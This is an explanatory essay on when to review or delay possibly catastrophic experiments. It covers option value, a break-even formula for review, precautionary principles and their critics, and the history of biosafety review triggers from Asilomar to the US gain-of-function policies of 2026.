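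Suppose a dam would be worth $60 million, and the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal chances. If we had to decide now, we would build, because the valley is worth $50 million on average. But suppose we will know its value in ten years. If we wait, we can keep the valley if it is worth $100 million and build the dam if it is worth nothing, which gives an average of $80 million. Waiting gains $20 million, minus whatever the dam would have earned in the meantime. The gain exists only because we can build the dam later but cannot undo the flooding. Economists call this gain *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

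Avoidable experiments have the same asymmetry, because a laboratory that postpones an experiment can still run it next year, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Delay can also have irreversible effects, though. A patient whom this year's research would have saved may be dead by next year, and a country that believes it is in an arms race may not be able to catch up later.

To be worthwhile, waiting must also produce information. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed the information would arrive whether or not the development went ahead. If we can learn only by running the experiment, postponing it teaches us nothing. A smaller or weaker version may then be the best source of information, as when RHIC's measurements helped to show that the LHC would be safe. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) later showed that in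 a simple choice between developing and not developing, the option value can never exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. A year's delay achieves nothing if nobody could learn anything in that time that would change the decision.

### When a year of review pays for itself

These considerations fit into a short formula. Let *b* be the cost of delaying an experiment for a year of review, including the benefits that arrive late. Let *p* be the probability that the experiment would cause a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it did, and *d* the probability that the review would find the danger, if there is one, and so prevent the loss. Without review, the expected loss is *pL*. With review it falls to *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, at a cost of *b*. The review is therefore worth its cost when *pdL* is greater than *b*, or

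*p* > *b* / (*dL*).

If eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each, roughly the figure American agencies use for preventing one death, *L* is $8 × 10¹⁶. A review that costs $1 billion and has an even chance of finding a real danger is then worthwhile when *p* is above 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 40 million.

The *p* in this formula has to include the chance that the safety argument is wrong. In the last section's example, including that chance raised the risk from one in a billion to one in a million. That increase would raise the review's expected benefit from less than its cost to 40 times its cost.

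The result depends just as much on *d*.

| Chance that the review finds a real danger (*d*) | Review is worth $1 billion if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 in 80 million |
| 50 percent | 1 in 40 million |
| 10 percent | 1 in 8 million |
| 1 percent | 1 in 800,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 80,000 |
| 0 | Never |

A review that cannot find the fault is worthless, however large the possible loss. Because *p* is the risk left after the project's own checks, *d* is the chance of finding what those checks missed. Reviewers who share the project's blind spots may add almost nothing, as happened when four engineering reviews missed the weak magnet at the LHC. A review is also worthless if the reviewers find the danger but the project continues anyway.

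The formula leaves out false alarms. If a review has a 5 percent chance of wrongly stopping a safe experiment worth $20 billion, the review's expected cost rises by $1 billion and the threshold doubles to 1 in 20 million. Delay can also cause deaths. If postponing medical research for a year would lead to 1,000 deaths, that alone would add $10 billion to *b* at the same value per life and raise the threshold to about 1 in 3.6 million.

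The formula eventually stops justifying another year of review, because each review that finds nothing is evidence against a danger. If *d* is 50 percent, a clean review roughly halves *p*. If *p* starts at one in a million, six annual reviews would be worthwhile and a seventh would not. In practice *d* would probably fall as well, because the reviewers would run out of new things to check, so the reviews would stop being worthwhile sooner, with more of the original doubt remaining.

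The value of *L* is the most open to dispute. World consumption per head is very roughly $10,000 a year, so Weitzman's figure of 100 times yearly consumption would value a life at $1 million and raise the threshold to 1 in 4 million. Counting Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives at $10 million each would lower the threshold to 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which would make a billion-dollar review worthwhile for almost anything with even a tiny chance of ending human history.

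### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to save a trillion people from torture. You don't believe it, but you can't be certain it's false. If you reply that the chance is too small even for a trillion people, the stranger names a bigger number. Someone who always maximises the expected outcome will eventually hand over the wallet. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. They use *fanaticism* for the underlying view that an outcome, however improbable, can outweigh any certain benefit if it is large enough.

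The break-even formula has the same weakness, because the threshold approaches zero as *L* grows. Nordhaus gives a similar example of an asteroid that could be deflected for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay even when the chance of a collision is 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Such reasoning does not reliably favour caution. Someone could claim that cancelling a physics experiment has a tiny chance of preventing a discovery that would later save humanity, and the same enormous stakes would then count against review. People can also pay only so much. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10 percent of national income if it were the only one, but spending that much on all twelve would take 120 percent.

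One response is to treat probabilities below some level, such as one in a million, as zero. This stops Pascal's mugger, and people already ignore small risks such as being hit by a meteorite. But small risks add up, and a million independent experiments, each with a one in a million risk of disaster, have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one. A project could also get below the cut-off by dividing its programme into parts and having each assessed separately. Weitzman objected that such cut-offs are arbitrary, and that a probability being small and imprecise is no reason to set it to exactly zero. A cut-off of one in a million would also have made the debate about RHIC unnecessary, since the published limits on the strangelet risk were as low as 1 in 50 million.

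Another response is to cap the loss assigned to any outcome, as Pindyck did. Once the loss reaches the cap, the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. The drawback is that any harm beyond the cap is ignored. If the cap is the value of everyone now alive, the loss of all later generations adds nothing to the harm of extinction, which anyone who values those generations will find hard to accept. Even with that cap, the case for many reviews remains strong, because the threshold of 1 in 40 million is already based only on people now alive.

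Finally, we could consider only dangers for which someone can describe a plausible mechanism. This excludes the mugger's magic and most invented catastrophes but keeps strangelets and black holes. Kent proposed something close to this, as did Ord and colleagues, in answer to the complaint that their reasoning would forbid everything. But someone has to judge what is plausible, and informed people disagree. Taleb and colleagues believe that genetically modified crops could cause worldwide ruin, because their genes can spread to wild plants and farmers grow a single crop over huge areas. Weitzman considered such a disaster extremely unlikely, because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature and the wild plants that survived should outcompete any modified plants that escape. Taleb and colleagues answer that natural variants spread slowly and harmful ones die out locally,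 whereas people can plant a new crop across whole continents within a few years.

Judgements of plausibility can also change quickly. A rule that required a plausible mechanism would have dismissed black holes at colliders in 1999 and taken them seriously in 2001, although nothing about the physical world had changed. The rule would exclude all dangers that no one has thought of. Such dangers are most likely in unprecedented experiments, but if novelty alone were a reason for review, nearly every new experiment would need it.

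## Versions of the precautionary principle and their critics

Governments also face dangers whose probability nobody can estimate, and since the 1980s many have turned to the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should guard against a serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, trace its first major appearance in a treaty to 1987, when North Sea countries adopted a version to control pollution. Part of its appeal comes from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, which people kept using because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time the proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

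### The parts of a precautionary rule

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that all versions of the precautionary principle share a three-part structure, which Turner and Hartzell describe. The *damage condition* is how bad the feared harm has to be. The *knowledge condition* is how strongly the evidence has to link the activity to the harm. The *remedy* is what someone must do when both conditions hold, which can range from funding more research to imposing a complete ban.

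Manson's most extreme example, the "catastrophe principle", requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. It fails for the same reason as Pascal's argument for believing in God. God might punish people who believe only to protect themselves, and a precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. A usable rule therefore needs a stricter knowledge condition. But Turner and Hartzell point out that if the condition is too strict, the rule no longer covers poorly understood dangers, which are the ones it was meant for.

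### One experiment under seven rules

Suppose a laboratory has built a new machine. Physicists can describe a way it might destroy the planet but cannot say how likely that is. If all goes well, the machine will answer a question of moderate scientific interest. The laboratory could switch it on now, have outsiders check the safety argument for a year first, or cancel the project.

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The laboratory cannot defend switching on the machine by saying that nobody has proved it dangerous. But on Turner and Hartzell's reading, it could go ahead for some other reason, such as wanting to beat a rival, and still comply fully with the declaration. European courts have also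 treated the principle as a permission. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes their view that when studies cannot settle whether a health risk exists, a government may restrict the activity, provided the restriction is objective and does not discriminate.

A conference at Wingspread, in the United States, produced a stronger version in 1998. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The decision process must be open and democratic, include the people who might be affected, and consider alternatives such as doing nothing. Under this version, the laboratory must show that the machine is safe before turning it on. Taleb and colleagues also put the burden on the proposer and ask for near-certainty that the activity is safe, but only for dangers of systemic ruin. Demanding near-certainty may amount to a ban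 when nobody can estimate the danger.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) began with *maximin*, a rule for choosing without probabilities. It tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is far too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

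- Nobody knows the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely unreliable.
- People care relatively little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

The machine meets the first three conditions, at least for people who can do without its results. If the feared mechanism is also realistic, maximin requires the laboratory to cancel. Even a year of review would not be enough unless it could rule out the mechanism completely, because the reviewers might miss the danger and the worst outcome would still be the end of the world. But if a rival will run the same experiment anyway, cancelling does not guarantee safety, and maximin gives little reason to prefer it.

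In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) proposed two narrower principles. Under the first, when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. This applies option value, and it favours a year of review if researchers could learn something useful in that year. Under the second, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) justifies this partly on the grounds that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions with immediate costs and distant benefits. The second principle supports at least a review of the machine, and perhaps cancellation.

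Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, leaves all three parts of the rule adjustable but requires the remedy to be proportionate, which means both consistent and efficient. A remedy is *consistent* if the rule that justifies it does not also count against it, and *efficient* if it is the least costly of the consistent remedies. Suppose the rule is to restrict anything that could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Neither reviewing nor cancelling this machine could plausibly cause a catastrophe, so both are consistent, and a review costs less. By itself, efficiency would favour an even less costly measure, such as a warning sign. Steel avoids this by having decision-makers choose a safety target first, but if the target is strict enough, only cancellation will meet it.

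| Rule | Harm feared | Evidence needed | What happens to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible | A threat, without full certainty | It may run, but lack of proof is no excuse for skipping precautions |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, without full certainty | It stays off until the laboratory shows it is safe |
| Taleb and colleagues | Systemic and irreversible ruin | A suspected risk | It stays off until safety is nearly certain |
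| Gardiner | Unacceptable | A realistic outcome of unknown probability | The laboratory cancels it |
| Sunstein, irreversible harm | Irreversible | Size and likelihood unknown | It waits while researchers learn more |
| Sunstein, catastrophic harm | Catastrophic | A possible worst case | It undergoes at least a review |
| Steel | Adjustable | Adjustable | It undergoes a review, or the laboratory cancels it if the safety target is very strict |

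Several of these results depend on whether a conceivable mechanism is also credible. Hopster notes that the philosopher Henry Shue calls the demand for a credible mechanism the principle's "anti-paranoia requirement". A credible mechanism need not be likely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik judges plausibility by criteria such as coherence, precedent and explanatory power, and accepts that a plausible threat may be almost impossible. Strangelets are arguably a threat of this kind.

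### Forbidding everything

The best-known objection to strong versions is that they forbid every option. If possible harm is enough to require regulation, it is also enough to rule out the regulation, which might do harm too. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) calls the strong form "literally paralyzing". Weak versions avoid this problem, but critics consider them trivial because no reasonable person insists on certainty before taking precautions.

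The charge of triviality is easier to answer, because people have often behaved as though they needed certainty before acting. Steel, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared cases where regulators acted too late with cases where critics say they were too cautious. Delay had repeatedly caused serious and lasting harm. Many of the supposed cases of excessive caution had involved no regulation at all, or only a mild measure such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin.

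Steel similarly objects that Gardiner's rule applies only when the decision is already easy, since anyone would prevent a catastrophe if they had almost nothing to lose by doing so. But people can still dispute a decision that is easy in principle. The physicists who defended the Brookhaven collider would probably have agreed that a modest discovery is worth less than the planet, but they disputed Gardiner's fourth condition, that the danger be realistic. Somebody had to judge whether they were right.

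Defenders of the precautionary principle often answer the charge of paralysis by ignoring threats below some threshold of evidence. Steel shows that this is not enough, because the evidence that a precaution would itself cause harm may also meet the threshold. His consistency test does better by rejecting any version of the principle that would also forbid the precaution it is used to justify. A ban on the machine passes because leaving it off has no terrible consequences. A ban on risky vaccine research during a deadly pandemic might fail, since the ban could itself contribute to a catastrophe. If no version of the principle passes, the principle cannot justify the ban, and people have to decide on some other basis.

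This answer still depends on knowing what counts as a catastrophe. A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that Steel never defines the word or explains how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. That gap is serious for climate policy, where both sides can point to large losses. It matters less for the machine, because hardly any loss from leaving it off is comparable to everyone's death.

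### The costs of caution

Precautions can also create risks. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. In every case the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scored the death of the lake as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5. The worst outcome is therefore a loss of 17 if people add the chemical and 12 if they do nothing, so under maximin, they should do nothing.

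Another cautious rule, *minimax regret*, gives the opposite advice. It compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances and picks the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Adding the chemical can fall short by at most 5, while doing nothing can fall short by 7. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have defended both rules as the correct reading of the precautionary principle. Caution alone therefore does not settle what to do when action and inaction are both dangerous.

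People can also die when a beneficial technology is blocked. Critics point out that many inventions that made life safer were themselves risky, so a society that stops risky innovation may end up less safe. One possible reply is that causing harm is worse than failing to do good, so it would be better to stop a useful project than to permit a deadly one. Steel rejects this reply because a ban is also an action, and the government is responsible for the harm the ban causes. He also rejects judging a precaution only by the danger it targets. For example, doctors who give antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection must also consider whether they are encouraging resistant bacteria.

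A better reply is to compare the losses caused by caution with the harm feared. Those losses are small for the machine but may be very large for medical research, so the case for stopping the research is weaker.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who compare an option with familiar consequences to one that depends heavily on unknown unknowns. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis limited to known risks will make the unfamiliar option look better than it is. That premise is questionable for science in general, which has produced many pleasant surprises. It is more convincing for a machine whose expected benefit is modest and whose worst outcome is extinction, because no pleasant surprise is likely to be as good as extinction is bad.

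### Peterson's theorem

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that the principle conflicts with basic requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains the more powerful of Peterson's two theorems. The theorem starts from a precautionary rule so weak that supporters of any version should accept it. Under this rule, if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and neither outcome is negligibly unlikely, people should prefer one act to the other when its fatal outcome is sufficiently less likely.

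Peterson proves that nobody can follow this rule and also meet three other requirements. People must be able to rank all their options consistently. They must not prefer one option to another if it is never better and sometimes worse. Under the third requirement, the "Archimedean condition", if a good outcome becomes less likely relative to a less good one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome must exactly make up for it.

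An example adapted from Boyer-Kassem's paper shows how the precautionary rule conflicts with simply weighing gains against losses. The first gamble offers a 25 percent chance each of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. The second offers a 15 percent chance each of gaining 10 and losing 10, and a 35 percent chance each of gaining 5 and losing 5. Both average zero, so someone who simply weighs gains against losses will be indifferent between them. But if losing 10 means death, the precautionary rule favours the second gamble because it carries a lower risk of death.

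Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but disputes its assumptions. Peterson's framework requires a complete list of possible outcomes, so it does not cover ignorance, where many people think precaution matters most. The Archimedean condition also assumes that ordinary benefits can compensate for a greater chance of a fatal outcome, which supporters of strict precaution deny. Finally, Peterson's rule compares acts only by the probability of each act's single most likely fatal outcome. Suppose one way of repairing a leaking nuclear plant has a 10 percent chance of killing the repair team through one particular fault, while another could kill them through any of five faults, each with a 4 percent chance. The rule favors the second method because 4 percent is less than 10 percent, although the total risk is twice as high.

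Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that all of these objections could be answered, and Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, stood by them. The dispute over trade-offs is the most important. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, model the principle with a "lexical" ranking, which puts avoiding catastrophe ahead of all ordinary benefits. Such a ranking can be coherent, but anyone who follows it strictly must give up any ordinary benefit, however large, for even a slight reduction in the chance of catastrophe, unless they treat small chances as zero. Most people would sometimes accept a slightly higher chance of catastrophe for a large enough benefit, and they can still be very cautious by giving catastrophe a large but finite weight.

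### Who has to prove what

Strong versions are also controversial because they shift the burden of proof to an activity's proponents. Critics object that nobody can prove an activity absolutely safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misunderstanding, because proponents would only have to meet a stated standard of evidence, just as opponents otherwise have to meet one to get an activity banned. Choosing that standard is difficult, and a laboratory planning an unprecedented experiment has no convention to follow. Toxicologists, by contrast, often set a limit for people by dividing the dose that animals tolerate by 100, which allows for uncertainty about differences between species.

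If an activity counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, the people who profit from it have a reason not to investigate its risks. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggested in 2007 that both sides should share the burden of proof. Opponents would first have to offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and proponents would then have to supply information about the activity before it could go ahead. This would prevent opponents from stopping a project by inventing a danger, while still requiring proponents to address credible ones.

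### From a ban to a review

Arcuri's proposal is about how to reach a decision, not what to decide. The Wingspread statement already contains procedural requirements, and other writers have developed them into complete schemes. Joel Tickner's has six steps, which include identifying the people involved, assigning responsibility and comparing alternatives, before anyone chooses a precaution. Per Sandin objects that a procedural version soon becomes so mixed up with other legal and moral rules that no recognisable principle is left. That is a problem for philosophers who want a single principle, but not necessarily for a government that wants a workable policy.

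A duty of external review is a procedural rule that could require a review before an experiment begins if the experiment might, through a plausible mechanism, do irreversible harm to outsiders. A review demands much less than a ban, and it also produces evidence. Alan Randall, whose book on precaution the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that the more likely a remedy is to produce evidence, the less evidence people should need before using it. A worry too vague to justify cancelling an experiment might therefore justify a year of checking.

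Review also fits most of the rules in the table. It is compatible with the Rio version, it gives researchers time to learn, and it is the least burdensome serious precaution that passes Steel's consistency test. Under the Wingspread version, the laboratory could use it to meet its burden of proof. Maximin is the main exception, since it requires cancellation if there is any realistic chance that reviewers will miss the danger.

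It is less clear that a duty of review avoids paralysis, because waiting for the reviewers can also do harm. No one can obey both a ban on an experiment and a requirement to run it, but the same reviewers can consider the dangers of running it and the dangers of waiting. The experiment is on hold during the review, however, so the procedure favours waiting for as long as it lasts. Delaying life-saving research for a year's review would lead to far fewer deaths than banning it for twenty years, but it could still lead to some, and for urgent research even a short delay may be too long.

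A deadline would limit the harm, but someone must decide what happens if the reviewers are still unsure when it passes. If the project may proceed by default, the reviewers have to find a fault in time to stop it. If it still needs their approval, the laboratory has to convince them, and reviewers who insist on removing all doubt can turn a review into a permanent ban. This is the same dispute about the burden of proof, but limited to the cases that a review has failed to settle.

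Risks that arise elsewhere are harder to deal with. A delay might allow a less careful competitor to run the experiment first, or encourage a laboratory to move to a country without the rule. Reviewers can consider these risks, but they cannot prevent them unless the rule also covers the competitor.

Peterson's theorem does not apply to a duty of review, because such a duty does not rank running the experiment above or below cancelling it. According to Boyer-Kassem, Peterson accepts that the precautionary principle could set general conditions on how people make decisions. But reviewers who can stop a project eventually have to choose whether to let it run, and if they refuse all trade-offs between benefits and catastrophic risk, they face the conflict Peterson described.

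Requiring review can also discourage research into an experiment's dangers. If the requirement applies only after someone has described a plausible mechanism for harm, a laboratory that wants to avoid delay has reason not to look for one, and to keep quiet if it finds one.

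## Which experiments should trigger review

A *review trigger* is the condition that obliges a project to undergo review. A government can base the trigger on something a laboratory would know anyway, such as which organism it works on, to avoid discouraging laboratories from looking for dangers. Most of the evidence on triggers comes from biology, because biologists have argued about them since 1974 and have tried several kinds.

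### A screening problem

Like a medical screening test, a trigger picks out the few cases that need closer examination. Suppose researchers propose 10,000 projects, of which 10 are dangerous. A trigger that catches 90 percent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones sends about 109 projects to review and misses one dangerous project. About one in 12 of the projects under review is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of those proposed. The break-even formula for a review therefore justifies spending about 80 times as much on each one.

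The harmless projects that the trigger flags lose time. The last column below assumes that each review takes 90 days.

| Dangerous projects caught | Harmless projects flagged | Sent to review | Dangerous projects missed | Total delay to harmless projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent | 15 | 5 | 2.5 years |
| 90 percent | 1 percent | 109 | 1 | 25 years |
| 90 percent | 5 percent | 509 | 1 | 123 years |
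| All | All | 10,000 | 0 | 2,460 years |

Because harmless projects are so much more common, the workload depends almost entirely on how many of them the trigger flags. Catching all ten dangerous projects instead of five adds only five reviews, but flagging 2 percent of the harmless projects instead of 1 percent adds a hundred.

We can count the projects that a trigger flags, but we have to guess how many dangerous ones it misses. Doctors can find out how many cases a screening test misses because those patients later fall ill, but nobody has been able to do this for dangerous experiments. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, found no source that definitively traced an illness or outbreak to experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Of the eight experts the auditors interviewed, one thought such research had caused the Covid-19 pandemic "beyond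 a reasonable doubt", while the other seven named no definite case.

### Lists, measurements, forecasts and novelty

The simplest trigger is a list. American policy on research that others could misuse, for example, long applied to 15 named pathogens and toxins. Researchers can check a list quickly, and two researchers will get the same answer. But a list can include only dangers that somebody has already recognised. GAO notes that the health department added certain hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses to its list of restricted agents in November 2021, well into the pandemic.

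A trigger can instead depend on a measured property, such as a virus's fatality rate. (For AI models, the usual measure is the computing power used in training.) Such a trigger covers organisms that nobody has listed, but it requires knowing which property matters. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) point out that Covid-19 caused worldwide devastation despite its low fatality rate because it is so contagious. Also, nobody can measure how an altered virus behaves until someone has made it, and by then the hazard already exists.

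A trigger based on foreseeable outcomes applies early enough, because it depends on what an experiment might produce. Its weakness is that the person forecasting those outcomes is usually the researcher who wants to do the experiment.

All three miss unknown unknowns, because each needs someone to have already thought of the dangerous organism, property or outcome. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile reported producing a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, so it would not have been on a list of human pathogens. The researchers had not been trying to make the virus deadlier, and they could measure its effect only after making it.

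A novelty trigger requires review when nobody has done anything similar before, so it can catch dangers nobody has imagined. It has to apply only to large departures from experience, such as a new class of organism, and lapse as experience accumulates. Otherwise it would flag everything, as in the last row of the table. Biologists tried something like this in the 1970s.

### Asilomar

By 1973 scientists could join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, where it would multiply. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with this *recombinant DNA*. They had no evidence of harm. Scientists generally complied, although the letter had no legal force.

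In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work, which had been paused for about seven months, could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should still wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines for the laboratories it supported. Researchers then tested some of the feared combinations under strict containment and found them much less dangerous than expected. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

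The pause was short and the rules loosened as evidence came in, which is how a novelty trigger should work. But we can learn little from Asilomar about whether such a trigger catches dangerous projects, since as far as anyone knows there were none. The review also wasn't external, because the scientists who wrote the rules wanted to do the experiments.

Over fifty years, the guidelines have also come to cover a great deal of harmless work and leave out some dangerous work. They still apply to a laboratory because it uses recombinant or synthetic genetic material, a technique that was once new and is now routine, whether or not its organisms are dangerous. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". According to a comparison published by NIH (2026), the new rules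 would include natural organisms that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions.

### Bird flu and the four reviews

H5N1 bird flu has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between people. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered the virus so it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. They wanted to know whether the virus might acquire this ability naturally. Their critics feared an accident or deliberate misuse. Outsiders debated the danger mainly after the viruses had been made, while the papers were awaiting publication.

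Flu researchers then voluntarily stopped such work until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In October 2014 the American government suspended funding for some *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research* reports that the trigger depended on both the virus and the expected result. It covered experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily through the air among mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, according to GAO's *High-Risk Research* (2023).

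The pause ended in 2017, when the health department adopted a new framework. Funding agencies, including NIH institutes, had to refer a proposal to a department-wide panel if they could "reasonably" anticipate that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The pathogen had to be both highly contagious and highly virulent. The framework did not cover unaltered natural pathogens, surveillance or vaccine production. The agencies did not have to follow the panel's advice.

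ASPR's *Research Reviews*, published by the office that coordinated the panel, lists four projects reviewed under the framework. Two were bird flu projects that had passed scientific review in 2013 and then become subject to the 2014 pause. The panel approved them with changes, and NIH released the funding in 2019, more than four years after the pause began. NIH did not fund the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two. Official accounts conflict on one of these: ASPR says the panel found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable, while GAO had reported that the panel found it acceptable with extra safeguards and that NIH funded a revised version using other methods.

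Four reviews may not be as few as it seems. GAO reports that from December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported between 200 and 300 projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins on its misuse list, but most had no reason to go to the panel because many of those agents could never cause a pandemic. The institute that funds most of this work also let applicants remove the parts that would need department-level review. The trigger may therefore have prevented some dangerous experiments, which would not be counted among the four.

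However, the trigger was vague. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* quotes the auditors as saying that the framework "allows for subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations". In January 2023 they recommended that the department define "reasonably anticipated", but it had not done so by December 2025.

### A wider trigger, then a much wider one

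The government's biosecurity advisers proposed extending review to a broader range of pathogens, including ones with low fatality rates. In May 2024 the White House adopted a policy that required special review for more studies but was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter rules since the bird flu dispute, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy deserved an A minus. He thought it much clearer than its predecessor but regretted that it would not give the public details of risky projects. The policy applied only to federally funded research.

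We never found out how well this trigger worked, because President Trump issued an executive order superseding it on 5 May 2025, the same month as the deadline for agencies to put it into practice. The order directed agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined by a list of outcomes that included making any pathogen resistant to useful drugs.

By July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis and reported that a senior official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. It objected that most of the tuberculosis studies examined how the bacterium already resists drugs and the immune system, and that some were designed to weaken the bacterium. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so delaying this work could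 itself lead to deaths.

NIH and its critics disagreed about a step in the screening in which staff at the infectious disease institute took a list of projects that might meet the definition and removed the ones they judged safe. In a statement reposted as OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the removals inappropriate and said the deputy director had ordered the full list to be paused. NIH's objection has some merit, because the people who removed projects worked for the institute that funded them.

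But a broad trigger causes a lot of needless delay unless a quick screening comes before the full review. In the example of 10,000 projects, suppose a trigger catches all ten dangerous projects and flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. Sending every flagged project to a 90-day review would delay the harmless ones by a combined 246 years. If someone first spent a week on each flagged project and cleared nine-tenths of the harmless ones, the total delay would fall to about 44 years, although a hurried reader might also clear a dangerous project by mistake. NIH could have had outsiders check the shortened list instead of abandoning it.

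### The position in late 2026

In July 2026 the White House released the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It abandons lists of pathogens and applies to any biological agent that could harm a living thing. It names seven outcomes of concern, including greater harmfulness, easier spread, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen. The government will not fund research that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the result could seriously damage society. Research that might produce one must go to a single national review body, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days.

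Researchers decide for themselves whether their work meets the definition and sign a statement of their decision. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements from researchers who decide it doesn't. In the example, 9,891 projects don't trigger review and one of them is dangerous, so nearly 2,500 random audits would have only a one in four chance of including it. Random audits are therefore mainly useful for deterring dishonest answers. The duty to keep checking is more useful against surprises, because researchers must stop if their work unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research and report it within 24 hours. That duty would have applied to something like the mousepox result, though only after the virus existed.

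The policy's definition of "has the potential" leaves a serious gap because it excludes outcomes that experts consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". Such outcomes can still be worth reviewing. Suppose a review costs $1 million, including the delay, and would have a 50% chance of detecting a danger, if one exists, that would otherwise kill 10 million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the break-even formula justifies review whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 50 million. Most experts would call a 1 in 50,000 chance highly unlikely, though it is a thousand times higher than that threshold.

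Scientists mainly complained that the policy was vague. Lipsitch said its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported.

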